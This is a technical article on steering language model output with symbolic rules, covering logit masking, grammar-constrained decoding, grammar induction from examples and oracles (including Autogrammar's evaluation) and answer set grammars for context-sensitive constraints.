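# Controlling language model output with symbolic rules learned from a corpus

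## How a rule can act on a language model

A language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece, which doesn't guarantee that the result will have a particular form. The model may leave a bracket out of a database query, or describe a product with a word the company never uses. One remedy is to put explicit rules around the model, or into the step where it picks the next word. People can write these rules by hand or extract them from a corpus, a body of texts, sentence pairs or logged outputs that shows what acceptable writing looks like. A learned rule may be a grammar, a logical condition, a table of word sequences, a rewriting pattern or a small program. A person can read any of these rules, and a computer can apply them to the model's output, even though nobody can read the model's own workings in the same way.

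### Tokens, logits and a worked example

A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, are the raw prediction scores before conversion into probabilities (Ahmed, 2026, *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*). The softmax function converts them by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so token i, with logit z_i, gets the probability e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The program then picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always choosing the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and starts the next step.

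Suppose a language model writing a restaurant listing has produced "The café serves", and only three tokens can come next. The tokens "cheap", "affordable" and "simple" have logits of 2.00, 1.31 and 0.21, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose the company's past listings never contain "cheap", and somebody turns that observation into a ban. The ban is a hard rule, which means it makes violating outputs impossible. The program sets the logit of "cheap" to minus infinity, which gives it probability zero. The other two probabilities add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.75 for "affordable" and 0.25 for "simple". The list of tokens that remain allowed is the mask, and generating text under a mask that the program recomputes at every token is constrained decoding. *The Hitchhiker's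 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes masking and rescaling as its core mechanism. "Affordable" is still three times as likely as "simple", so at this step the mask preserves the model's relative preferences among the allowed tokens. That may not hold over a whole text, because banning one word can lead to a sentence the model would rarely have produced otherwise, an effect called distortion.

A soft rule only makes some outputs more or less likely. If the old listings contain "cheap" only rarely, the program might halve its weight from 0.6 to 0.3. The three weights then sum to 0.7, and rescaling gives about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, so the word still appears in three drafts out of seven on average. Halving a weight subtracts the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, from the word's logit, whereas the hard rule subtracts infinity. A milder rule that cut the weight by only a third would leave "cheap"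 as the most likely word, and greedy decoding would still choose it every time.

### What makes a rule symbolic

The ban on "cheap" is symbolic in that a person can read, edit and check it without running the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for approaches based on explicit symbol manipulation, often formal logic. The model's tendency to use "cheap" is spread across many numerical weights, so no one can remove it by deleting a line. "Neurosymbolic" work combines symbolic methods with neural networks.

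De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and they offer one. A logic function gives a non-zero value only to the possibilities that a formula selects. A belief function, usually a neural network, gives each possibility a weight. Neurosymbolic inference multiplies the two and adds up the products. In the café example, this gives 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, the number the mask divides by. Their framework also admits logics with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, where the factor of one half for "cheap" fits naturally. The definition does not specify where the formula comes from, and finding it is a large part of the work when the rules must be learned from a corpus.

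### From corpus to checked output

Controlling output with learned rules involves collecting a corpus, learning rules from it, applying them during generation and checking the result. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogrammar, a system from Amazon Web Services and Purdue University that illustrates these stages. Autogrammar starts from logs of programs that a language model has already tried to write in a specialised query language, each labelled valid or invalid. A program or service that can label any output this way is called an oracle. In the learning phase, an agent proposes a grammar, tests it on the labelled examples and revises it. In the deployment phase, a constrained-decoding tool uses the grammar to constrain the new queries the model writes.

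Learning a grammar is useful because many small languages, unlike general-purpose programming languages, don't come with one. Cheang and colleagues counted at least 59 small, special-purpose languages across Amazon's cloud services, and 23% of the 416 services they examined take at least one input in such a language. Proprietary query languages and vendors' own formats often have no public grammar, and writing one by hand is slow and error-prone.

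A rule set learned from examples can accept bad texts, or it can reject good ones because the corpus happened to contain nothing like them. Coverage is the share of legitimate texts that the rules accept. If the word "cheap" happens to be missing from fifty listings, a hard rule learned from them would forbid it, whereas a soft rule would only make it less likely. This is a good reason to test learned rules on texts that were not used to learn them. The finished output also needs to be checked, both for validity (whether it obeys the rules) and for faithfulness to the source, because a listing can obey every rule and still give the wrong price.

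### Where a rule can act

A rule can act before the model reads anything, by deciding what goes into the prompt. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of coupling a language model with a rule engine, and several of them use rules in this way. One design sends the model exactly the stored statements that the rules select, at most 32 by default, and records which ones it sent. This gives a firm guarantee about the input but only a weak one about the output, because the model cannot copy a statement it never received but can still make something up.

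Rules that act on the logits are usually soft. Ahmed counts which words follow which in a corpus, such as *Don Quixote*, and adds to each token's logit a term that depends on how often that token follows the current words in the corpus. A single number sets the strength of the effect, and at zero the model's output is unchanged.

A mask makes the rule a hard constraint by setting the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a simple example from JSON, a common format for structured data. After an opening brace, only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow, so the mask blocks every other token. A token may stay only if the text including it still has at least one valid completion. Otherwise the model could reach a point where every continuation breaks the rule. *ChopChop* (2025) builds this condition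 into its general account of constrained decoding and defines two desirable properties. A method is sound if every text it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every text that satisfies the constraint. The ban on "cheap" is easy to make sound, but making it complete takes more care, because a program that blocks the letters "cheap" wherever they occur also blocks "cheaper" and "cheapest", even if the rule was meant to forbid only "cheap".

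Another option is to let the model finish, test the whole text and ask again if it fails. Autogrammar does this with its own agent, rejecting any step that breaks one of its working rules and requesting another. For computer code, *AGDecode* (2026) contrasts repairing a finished program with masking, which prunes during generation so that the invalid program never appears. A check on finished text can use any test a computer can run, including conditions that can't be expressed token by token. But success depends on how often the model's attempts pass. If each attempt passes with probability one half, independently of the others, eight attempts in a row fail about once in 256 cases. If each passes with probability 0.05, all eight fail about two times out of three. Feedback can improve these odds, and Handschuh and colleagues report that error messages naming the fix doubled the number of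 repairs that worked at the first request.

Finally, rules can replace the model. In Lango and Dušek (2025), *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, several language-model agents write and test a Python program that turns data records into sentences, and the program then generates text without them. An earlier version, described in Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, ran on a single ordinary processor in a fraction of the time that neural systems need. Because the rules produce all the text, there is no language model to handle inputs that they don't cover.

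### Regular, context-free and context-sensitive rules

Rules also differ in how much of the text a program must track to apply them. A date in the form 2026-12-05 follows a regular rule: four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits. The program needs to know only how far along the pattern it is, so a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, is enough. Each state determines which characters may come next, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes how this steers a model towards tokens that fit the pattern.

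No fixed number of states is enough to match brackets in arithmetic, because brackets can nest to any depth. In (2 × (3 + 4)), every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket. A context-free grammar handles nesting with rewriting rules that refer to themselves. For example, a rule might define an expression as either a number or the sequence of an opening bracket, an expression, an operator, another expression and a closing bracket. *XGrammar-2* (2026) notes that most constrained-decoding methods describe their grammars in this form.

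A context-sensitive rule links distant parts of a text. In a recipe, for example, the steps may use only ingredients from the list at the top. A context-free grammar can require an ingredient at a given point in step four, but it cannot in general require one from this recipe's list, because the grammar was written before the list existed. The same problem arises with names in code. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a line that a small model wrote in a specialised programming language. The line was grammatical, but one operand was the name of a memory buffer that the program had never declared.

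### Why prompting and fine-tuning leave a gap

The usual ways to control a model are to put the instruction in the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on suitable examples. Both change probabilities, so an unwanted token becomes less likely, but the program can still draw it. As Zhang and colleagues put it, only a mask removes a continuation from the support set, the set of tokens the program can draw.

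For simple instructions, this may hardly matter. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two small, now old models with bans on such things as commas, semicolons and bullet points, using 120 answers for each ban. On average, about 94% and 96% of the models' answers complied. The exception was the ban on colons, which Llama-3.1-8B followed in only 65.8% of its answers because it kept producing headings such as "Step 1:". Masking every token that contains a colon would have guaranteed 100% compliance.

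Prompting works less well as the number of simultaneous instructions grows. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, each with one to three format requirements that a program can check, and includes only tasks for which a strong model had found a fully correct answer within eight tries. The best of fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%, although leading models get nearly perfect scores on older single-turn tests. Conversation length had no detectable effect, but most models' pass rate with three requirements at once was about a third of their rate with one. Newer models will probably do better, and the benchmark did not test whether masks would have closed the gap. It does show that a correct answer can be within a strong model's reach and still not appear on a single attempt.

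However, someone with a handful of rules and a strong model may well need only a good prompt. Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that had the rules in its prompt with a hybrid in which a rule engine made the decisions. In conversations of up to 48 questions, the model alone got at least 58 of 60 runs right, which was not reliably different from the hybrid's 60. It got only 39 right at 64 questions and 31 at 96, while the hybrid made no mistakes. The protocols were synthetic and mostly tested with one family of models, so these results give only a rough idea of the length at which a model alone starts to fail.

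Another drawback of fine-tuning is that nobody can tell from the trained model what effect it had. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned from recipes that replaced the five ingredients with substitutes, and another from a reward for leaving them out. On 100 new dishes, the share of answers free of all five rose from 4% to about 90% with either method. When asked to name what it avoided, the model listed an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients before training, 0.16 after training with substitutes and 0.07 after training with the reward. Its knowledge of ordinary cooking also suffered. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five in 93% of its answers before training, 36% after training with substitutes and 14% after training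 with the reward.

The result calls for caution because it comes from one small model, and because when Agarwal asked that model which ingredients it would use for a particular dish, its answers predicted its later recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Still, the model could not state the rule, whereas an operator can read a rule directly from a list of five banned words. A crude mask built from that list would share one fault with the trained model, since it would also keep "garlic" out of a description of what other cooks do. But the operator can see why, and can lift the mask for that question without retraining the model.

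### From written templates to learned ones

Rules for generating text are much older than language models. In the 1980s and early 1990s, programs reported on data by filling in hand-written templates, and around 2010 researchers began to derive templates by clustering similar sentences. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018), in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation*, moved the templates inside a neural network. From 2019 on, researchers compiled rules into automata that mask a model's output, and in 2021 Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau ran a parser alongside a pretrained model to reject tokens that could not continue a valid query. By 2023 Geng and colleagues had shown that off-the-shelf models constrained by a grammar could match models with task-specific training on some structured tasks. Other systems enforce more than grammar. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026)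 lists NeuroLogic, which enforces logical conditions on keywords, and Synchromesh, which adds rules about the scope and type of names in code.

The 2018 model learned its rules from a corpus and then generated text under them. Its task was to describe a set of records, such as a restaurant's name, cuisine and price range. The network passes through numbered hidden states, and each state produces a segment of at most four words, some copied from the records. Nobody labels the states. Training maximises the probability of the corpus texts, summed over every possible way of dividing them into segments and assigning states. The program then finds the most probable segments and states for each training text. In one example, state 55 produced "The Golden Palace", state 59 "is a", state 12 "coffee shop", state 3 "providing", state 50 "Indian" and state 1 "food". The hundred most common sequences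 of states became the templates. To describe a new restaurant, the program restricts the network to one of these sequences and searches for the most probable words that fit it.

Wiseman and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with human-written texts on a scale from 0 to 100. On restaurant descriptions, the better version of their model scored 59.8, compared with 65.9 for an ordinary neural system and 43.8 for a simple method that swapped new facts into old sentences. On a larger set of biographies, it matched the neural systems of 2016 at about 35, but a newer system had already reached 43.7. So using templates lowered quality somewhat, but a user could reorder the facts or leave one out by picking another template.

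Some datasets gave more readable templates than others. States are identified only by number, so a reader has to infer each state's role from the phrases it produces. In the restaurant model, about 82% of the words in a typical state came from a single type of record. For the biographies, which had some 1,700 record types and only 135 states, the figure was about 38%. Following a template could also produce an error. The records for one pub listed a riverside location but no cuisine. The template still had a slot between "providing" and "food", and the model filled it with the location, so the output matched the template but described the pub as "providing riverside food".

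Most later work on large pretrained models dropped this learning step and took the grammar as given. This works for a well-documented programming language, but Cheang and colleagues point out that many small languages have no public grammar, so one must be learned before constrained decoding can begin.

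## Learning a grammar from valid and invalid examples

Grammar induction infers rewriting rules that could have produced a set of sample texts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Free Grammar Inference for Complex Programming Languages in Black Box Settings*, give the rules S → aSb and S → ab as a small example. A program starts with S and applies either rule until only a and b remain. Applying the second rule immediately gives ab, and applying the first rule once beforehand gives aabb. The first rule can be repeated any number of times, so the two rules describe infinitely many strings. S is a nonterminal, a placeholder that the rules replace, while a and b are terminals, which stay in the finished text. In a context-free grammar, the left side of every rule is a single nonterminal, so a rule applies regardless of the symbols around that nonterminal.

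Suppose a corpus contains ab, aabb and aaabbb. The two rules above fit it. So does a grammar that accepts only these three strings, one that accepts any run of a's followed by any run of b's, and one that accepts every string of a's and b's. Another valid example, such as aaaabbbb, rules out the first of these three. No valid example can rule out the other two, because they accept everything the true grammar accepts, but the invalid example aab rules out both.

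### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold formalized this problem in 1967. In his model, a learner receives one string at a time and guesses the language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually become correct and stop changing. Gold distinguishes a "text", which presents only valid strings, from an "informant", which presents all strings and labels each as valid or invalid (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography). A learner can identify any context-sensitive language from an informant, but no learner can identify every regular language from a text. The same limit applies to context-free languages, since they include the regular ones.

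*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the proof, which works for the strings above. Let L1 contain only ab, let L2 add aabb, let L3 add aaabbb, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of this kind. A teacher repeats ab until the learner guesses L1, then mixes in aabb until it guesses L2, and continues up the sequence. If the learner follows forever, the teacher presents every string in L∞, but the learner never settles on L∞. If the learner instead jumps to L∞ while the teacher is still showing strings from L3, the teacher can keep showing only those strings forever, and the learner fails to identify L3. Labels let the learner avoid both failures, because it can guess L∞ until it sees, say, aaaabbbb labelled invalid, and then fall back to L3, or lower if a shorter string is also labelled invalid.

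As Johnson points out, Gold's theorem concerns classes of languages, since a program that always guesses the same language "learns" that one trivially. The theorem holds for every learner, whatever its memory or biases, so a cleverer algorithm cannot get around it. Knowing in advance that the target belongs to a narrower class can help. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites one such class, Angluin's pattern languages, which a learner can identify from valid examples alone. Gold also required the learner to get the language exactly right, but a slightly wrong grammar may still be useful.

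Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) contrasts Gold's theorem with a result from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which shows that for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only valid strings can eventually produce new valid ones forever. Such a learner can succeed by producing strings from only part of the language. A grammar used as a mask must separate all valid strings from invalid ones, so invalid examples help a great deal in learning it.

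### Merging substrings with an oracle

The most useful invalid examples are near misses, but few corpora contain many. *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen, 2021) argues that an oracle, such as an existing parser, is easier to obtain than good invalid examples. The paper's system, Arvada, varies valid examples and submits the results to the oracle.

In Kulkarni and colleagues' worked example, Arvada receives two short programs, "while true & false do L = n" and "L = n ; L = (n+n)". It first treats each program as a flat sequence of symbols. It then groups neighbouring symbols, such as (n+n), under a new node, a step called bubbling. To test whether the new node is a real unit of the language, Arvada tries to merge it with an existing one. It replaces n with (n+n) and (n+n) with n, which produces programs such as "L = n ; L = n" and "L = ((n+n)+(n+n))". The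 oracle accepts them all, so Arvada treats the two as interchangeable and records the rule number → (number + number) | n, where the vertical bar means "or". Because the rule refers to itself, the grammar now covers sums nested to any depth, although neither example contained a nested sum.

Most bubbles fail this test. Grouping the letters "hile" from "while" and swapping them with L gives "hile = n", which the oracle rejects, so Arvada discards the group. Others can merge only with each other, as with "true" and "false", and Arvada therefore also tries bubbles in pairs. With readable names in place of Arvada's numbered ones, the finished grammar is:

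- statement → while condition do statement | L = number | statement ; statement
- condition → condition & condition | true | false
- number → (number + number) | n

The real language also allows a comparison, n == n, as a condition. The learned grammar rejects valid texts that contain one, because neither example did.

Arvada can also accept a merge it should reject, because it samples at most 50 strings for each replacement check. The order of merges matters too, because accepting a poor merge early can block better ones later. In the flat version of the first program, for example, "e & false" can replace the "e" at the end of "true". Kulkarni and colleagues ran Arvada ten times on each of eleven languages and measured recall, the share of held-out valid strings that the grammar covers, and precision, the share of strings generated from the grammar that the oracle accepts. For JSON, average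 recall was 1.00 and precision 0.95. For JavaScript, they were 0.30 and 0.42, after an average of about 13 hours and 142,000 oracle queries per run.

Later systems have attempted larger languages. Li and colleagues report that Arvada and two successors, TreeVada and Kedavra, could not produce grammars for C, C++ or Java within 48 hours, but that their own system, Crucio, could because it first breaks the examples into short pieces. The quality of those grammars is disputed. In *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting*, Arefin, Arefin and colleagues (2026) object that Crucio's evaluation measured precision on one version of the grammar and recall on a more permissive one. They add that it measured precision by regenerating one fragment of a valid program and leaving the rest unchanged, which hides errors in the larger structure. Using Crucio's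 logs, they found that generating whole programs instead lowered precision from 0.75 to 0.05 for Java and from 0.65 to 0.02 for C.

Arefin and colleagues' system, XVADA, learns some rules that Arvada's swap test excludes. Suppose a language allows one minus sign before a number but never two. Arvada tests whether -9 and 9 are interchangeable everywhere, including inside -9. This produces --9, which the oracle rejects, so Arvada never learns the rule for negative numbers. XVADA inserts an extra nonterminal between the number and its surroundings, so the test exchanges only whole numbers, signs included. It also prunes parts of the examples, such as the "else" branch of a conditional, so that the shorter form gets its own rule. Arvada and TreeVada don't do this pruning, so if every sample Java program names a superclass, they never learn that programs may omit it.

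### Autogrammar: learning from logs

These systems may send an oracle many thousands of made-up strings, which is harmless when the oracle is a parser on the researcher's own computer. Cheang and colleagues built Autogrammar, published in August 2026, for query languages accessed through paid, rate-limited services, where a test query might also have side effects. Autogrammar therefore relies on the language's official documentation and on logs of past calls, treating the calls that succeeded as valid examples.

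At each step, a language model picks one of a fixed set of actions. It can propose a grammar, evaluate a grammar against all the training examples, add or remove examples, use the documentation to write new test strings that target a grammar's weak points, or return a final grammar. The run ends when a grammar accepts the valid examples and rejects the invalid ones, or when the model reaches a resource limit.

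Cheang and colleagues restrict these choices with linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step", and W means "until", without requiring that the awaited event ever happens. One rule stops the agent from wasting time by evaluating the same grammar twice on the same data. In slightly simplified form, it is

G(eval(x) → X(¬eval(x) W changed)),

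where "changed" means that the agent has added or removed an example. So once the agent has evaluated grammar x, it may not do so again until the examples change. Other rules allow it to evaluate only grammars it has already proposed, to write test strings for a given grammar only once, and, in the faster versions, to do nothing after 120 minutes except return a grammar. Since no action on the menu reads the held-out test data, the agent can't train on it by accident.

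Cheang and colleagues evaluated the method on three query languages. They had 40,167 valid and 1,016 invalid examples for Amazon's CloudWatch Logs Insights, 1,369 valid and 354 invalid for the Dynatrace Query Language, and 821 valid and 17 invalid for Datadog Search Syntax. For five-fold cross-validation, they split each set into five parts with similar proportions of invalid examples, learned a grammar from four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. With Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions and no time limit, precision averaged 0.999 for CloudWatch, 1.000 for Dynatrace and 0.910 for Datadog.

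The baselines did far worse. Arvada, using the CloudWatch team's own grammar as its oracle, made about 63,000 queries and took 14.6 hours per run, and its precision was 0.025. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the documentation and asked directly for a grammar, scored 0.046, 0.228 and 0.023 on the three languages. Adding 20 valid and 20 invalid examples to the prompt raised these scores to 0.074, 0.510 and 0.115. *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025) cites earlier research that also suggests language models alone have limited ability to learn formal grammars from sample programs. However, Autogrammar could test its grammars on thousands of examples, while the baseline prompt contained only forty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from the extra data.

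### What the precision figures measure

A classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags that it flags correctly. A precision of 0.025 would be very surprising if the grammar flagged valid queries, as Cheang and colleagues' description of it as a classifier of successful calls suggests. About 97.5% of the CloudWatch examples are valid, so a grammar that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.975. If a grammar had only memorised its training examples, nearly all the queries it accepted would be valid.

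Precision here must be the share of rejected queries that are invalid, and recall the share of invalid queries that the grammar rejects, because the reported figures fit these definitions. Invalid examples make up 2.5% of the CloudWatch data, so a grammar that rejected everything would have a precision of 0.025, the same as Arvada's. They make up 20.5% of the Dynatrace data and 2.0% of the Datadog data, close to the precision of 0.228 and 0.023 for the prompt that used only documentation. Datadog's recall also fits. Its 17 invalid examples are split across five folds, with three or four in each. If the grammar missed one invalid query in a fold of four and none elsewhere, recall would be 0.75 in that fold and 1 in the others. The average would be 0.950 with a standard deviation of 0.112, which matches the reported values to three decimal places.

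Arvada's score means that 97.5% of the queries its grammar rejected were valid, not that the grammar rejected 97.5% of valid queries, as Cheang and colleagues write. A grammar that rejected one query in ten at random would also score about 0.025, so we can't infer from this score alone how many valid queries Arvada's grammar blocked. Cheang and colleagues do describe the grammar as little more than a memorisation of the examples, in which case it probably blocked most valid queries. They blame CloudWatch, which accepts arbitrary text as a search filter and so gives Arvada few rejections to learn from. This explanation is puzzling because Arvada generalises when the oracle accepts a swap, so a permissive oracle should make its grammar too loose. Perhaps bad early merges blocked the useful ones.

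On this reading, Autogrammar's grammars are lenient. For CloudWatch, the unlimited version had a recall of 0.555, so it rejected a little over half of the invalid queries. Its precision of 0.999 corresponds to roughly one wrongly rejected query among 40,167. Datadog's lower precision of 0.910 could result from only two wrong rejections among 821 valid queries, one in a fold with four correct rejections and one in a fold with three. The grammars therefore accept nearly all queries like those in the logs. Some of the invalid queries they accepted may contain errors that no context-free grammar can rule out, such as a mismatch between distant names. Logic-based learning is better suited to catching these errors.

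The other versions of Autogrammar show which inputs matter. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Version | CloudWatch | Dynatrace | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 0.999 / 0.555 | 1.000 / 0.514 | 0.910 / 0.950 |
| Two-hour limit | 0.989 / 0.176 | 1.000 / 0.545 | 0.883 / 1.000 |
| Two-hour limit, no documentation | 0.988 / 0.584 | 0.975 / 0.644 | 0.768 / 1.000 |
| Two-hour limit, no logs | 0.113 / 0.306 | 0.892 / 0.477 | 0.770 / 0.950 |

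The logs were crucial for CloudWatch. Without them, the grammar wrongly rejected roughly 2,400 valid queries, or 6% of the total, as estimated from the two scores. The documentation was mostly unnecessary, and removing it caused only one statistically significant loss, the small drop in precision for Dynatrace. On CloudWatch, recall under the two-hour limit was much higher without documentation, possibly because the agent spent its time on the examples instead of reading. The Datadog figures are weak evidence because they are based on only 17 invalid examples.

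Cheang and colleagues emphasise that the time limit made the system 3.8 times faster with no significant loss of precision. Without the limit, it took an average of 461 minutes on CloudWatch. But a grammar that rejects only the most obvious mistakes will also have excellent precision, and the faster CloudWatch grammar missed more than four fifths of the invalid queries.

### Testing the grammar on new queries

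To test whether the grammars help in practice, Cheang and colleagues asked six language models to write CloudWatch queries for ten real questions about Autogrammar's own logs, such as how long its different versions had run. Each model attempted each question 100 times. In one condition, the program ran the model's query without checking it. In the others, it first checked the query with a grammar, either Autogrammar's or the one the CloudWatch team maintains, and asked the model again if the query failed, up to five attempts in total.

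With Autogrammar's learned grammar, significantly more queries ran successfully on eight of the ten tasks. The grammar also did significantly better than the professional one on one task and about as well on the other nine. Since the tasks were new, these results are some evidence that the grammar generalises beyond the logs it was learned from.

Cheang and colleagues describe this set-up as a simple form of grammar-constrained decoding, but they used the grammar only to check finished queries, not to mask tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a mask would have worked or how much distortion it would have caused. It also counted a query as successful if the service ran it without an error. A service that accepts arbitrary text as a filter will run many queries that don't answer the question, so the gains are in validity, and the test gives little evidence of whether the models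 retrieved the right data.

### Predicting a grammar for each request

Autogrammar learns one grammar for a whole language and reuses it. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead have the model predict a small grammar for each request and then write the program using that grammar. They assume that an expert has already written a full grammar. For each example in the prompt, a parser finds the rules of the full grammar that the correct program uses. The prompt shows the request, then those rules, then the program, and the model follows the same pattern for the new request.

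One of the requests is to add a meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM. The model first writes a grammar in which the only date is "Wednesday", the only time is "NumberPM(3)", and an attendee is either "Jean" or "FindManager(" followed by another attendee and a closing bracket. It then writes the calendar command. If the model writes "Jean's Manager" where the grammar requires "FindManager(Jean)", a parser finds the longest valid prefix of the command and lists what may come next, which is either "Jean" or "FindManager(". The program picks the option to which the model assigns the higher probability, and the model continues from there.

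Wang and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on questions about US geography (GeoQuery), calendar requests (SMCalFlow) and questions about toy blocks (Overnight). They gave the model only 16 or 32 examples. The table gives the percentage of the model's programs that matched the correct one.

| Method | GeoQuery | SMCalFlow | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.7 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
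| Ordinary prompt, output constrained by the full grammar | 61.1 | 49.2 | 29.3 |
| Predicted grammar, no constraints | 67.1 | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| Predicted grammar, both steps constrained | 69.6 | 52.4 | 37.6 |
| Correct small grammar supplied, output constrained | 95.7 | 83.6 | 74.4 |

Most of the improvement came from making the model choose its rules before writing rather than from enforcing them. Constraining the output with the full grammar barely helped on two of the tasks, which suggests that Codex's programs were usually grammatical already and that its mistakes were of other kinds. The method was especially useful for functions that appeared in none of the examples. When Wang and colleagues removed eight functions from the GeoQuery examples and left them only in the full grammar, accuracy on questions that needed them was 63.3% with an ordinary prompt and 90.8% with grammar prompting.

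Constrained decoding roughly tripled the number of calls to the model, and grammar prompting did not improve results on languages that the model probably knew well from training, such as SQL. The last row of the table also shows how much the results depend on the predicted grammar. If that grammar omits a rule the request needs, enforcing it prevents the model from writing the right program, but the error affects only that request. An error in a grammar from Autogrammar would affect every later query, but an engineer could find it and correct it once. The two methods could also work together, because grammar prompting needs a full grammar to choose from, and Autogrammar may be the easiest way to get one for many small query languages.

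## Learning rules that link distant parts of a text

Context-free grammars can't express every rule that a text has to obey. The standard example is the rule that a string must contain some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's, as in abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc. The earlier rule S → aSb keeps two counts equal, but no set of context-free rules can keep all three equal in this pattern.

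This is because a grammar has only finitely many nonterminals. In the derivation of a long enough string, some nonterminal must reappear inside its own expansion, and repeating that part of the derivation produces another string that the grammar accepts. The repetition adds text in at most two places, one on each side of the inner nonterminal. If each added piece contains only one kind of letter, the count of at least one of the three letters stays the same, so the counts no longer match. If a piece mixes letters, repeating it puts them in the wrong order.

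Names in computer code cause a similar problem. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a program that declares one name and then uses it. Without its fixed words, the program is the name written twice with a marker in between, as in ab#ab. Context-free rules can't match a string to a copy of itself if names may use at least two different letters, although they can match it to its mirror image, as in ab#ba, because nesting pairs the first letter with the last. Robert Floyd published a similar result about the programming language ALGOL 60 in 1962.

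Language models break such links far more often than they break the surrounding syntax. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) tested models on three artificial languages whose rules included equal counts and exact copies. Llama 3.2 1B satisfied the context-free part of the rules in 79% of its strings but all of the rules in only 23%. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 99% and 39%. A context-free mask would therefore have removed almost none of the larger model's errors.

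### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is a family of methods that learn logical rules from examples. The user supplies background rules B, positive examples E+ that the learned rules should accept, and negative examples E− that they should reject. A program then searches a set of candidate rules S_M, called the hypothesis space, for a subset H that gets the examples right. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, write this task as ⟨B, S_M, ⟨E+, E−⟩⟩. In the general version, H is penalized for its length and for each example it gets wrong, and the program looks for the subset with the lowest total penalty.

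ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is one such program. It learns rules in answer set programming, a logic language in which "h :- b1, b2" means that h is true if b1 and b2 are both true. A rule with nothing to the left of ":-" is a constraint, which rules out any solution in which everything on the right holds. The expression "not p" holds when nothing makes p true. A solver computes the answer sets, the minimal collections of facts that satisfy the program.

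*Partial Interpretations*, a page of ILASP's documentation, uses coins to show the effect of a negative example. Under the rules, every coin lands on either heads or tails, so two coins would give four answer sets. A negative example forbids any answer set in which coin c1 lands on tails. ILASP adds the fact heads(c1), which removes those answer sets. The constraint ":- tails(c1)." would have the same effect, but the page's settings don't allow a constraint to name a particular coin. What ILASP learns therefore depends on both the examples and the hypothesis space, which a person has to define.

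According to *Turning 30* (2020), a review of the field, ILASP can learn hard constraints of this kind, but classical systems for inductive logic programming cannot. ILASP is slower, however. Rader and Russo describe a related system, FastLAS, that handles larger problems but cannot learn recursive rules, which refer to themselves.

### An answer set grammar by hand

Law, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *Representing and Learning Grammars in Answer Set Programming*, attached such logical rules to a context-free grammar and called the result an answer set grammar. For equal counts, its rules are as follows, with the annotations put into words:

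| Context-free rule | Annotation |
|---|---|
| string → A-run B-run C-run | reject if the B-run differs in size from the A-run; reject if the C-run does |
| A-run → a A-run | the size is one more than the size of the inner A-run |
| A-run → (nothing) | the size is 0 |

B-runs and C-runs have the same two rules with their own letters. Without the annotations, this is an ordinary grammar that accepts any number of a's, then any number of b's, then any number of c's. The annotations count the letters in each run and compare the totals. The first of the top rule's two constraints is ":- size(X)@1, not size(X)@2." The number after the @ sign gives a position on the right of the arrow, so size(X)@2 refers to the size of the B-run.

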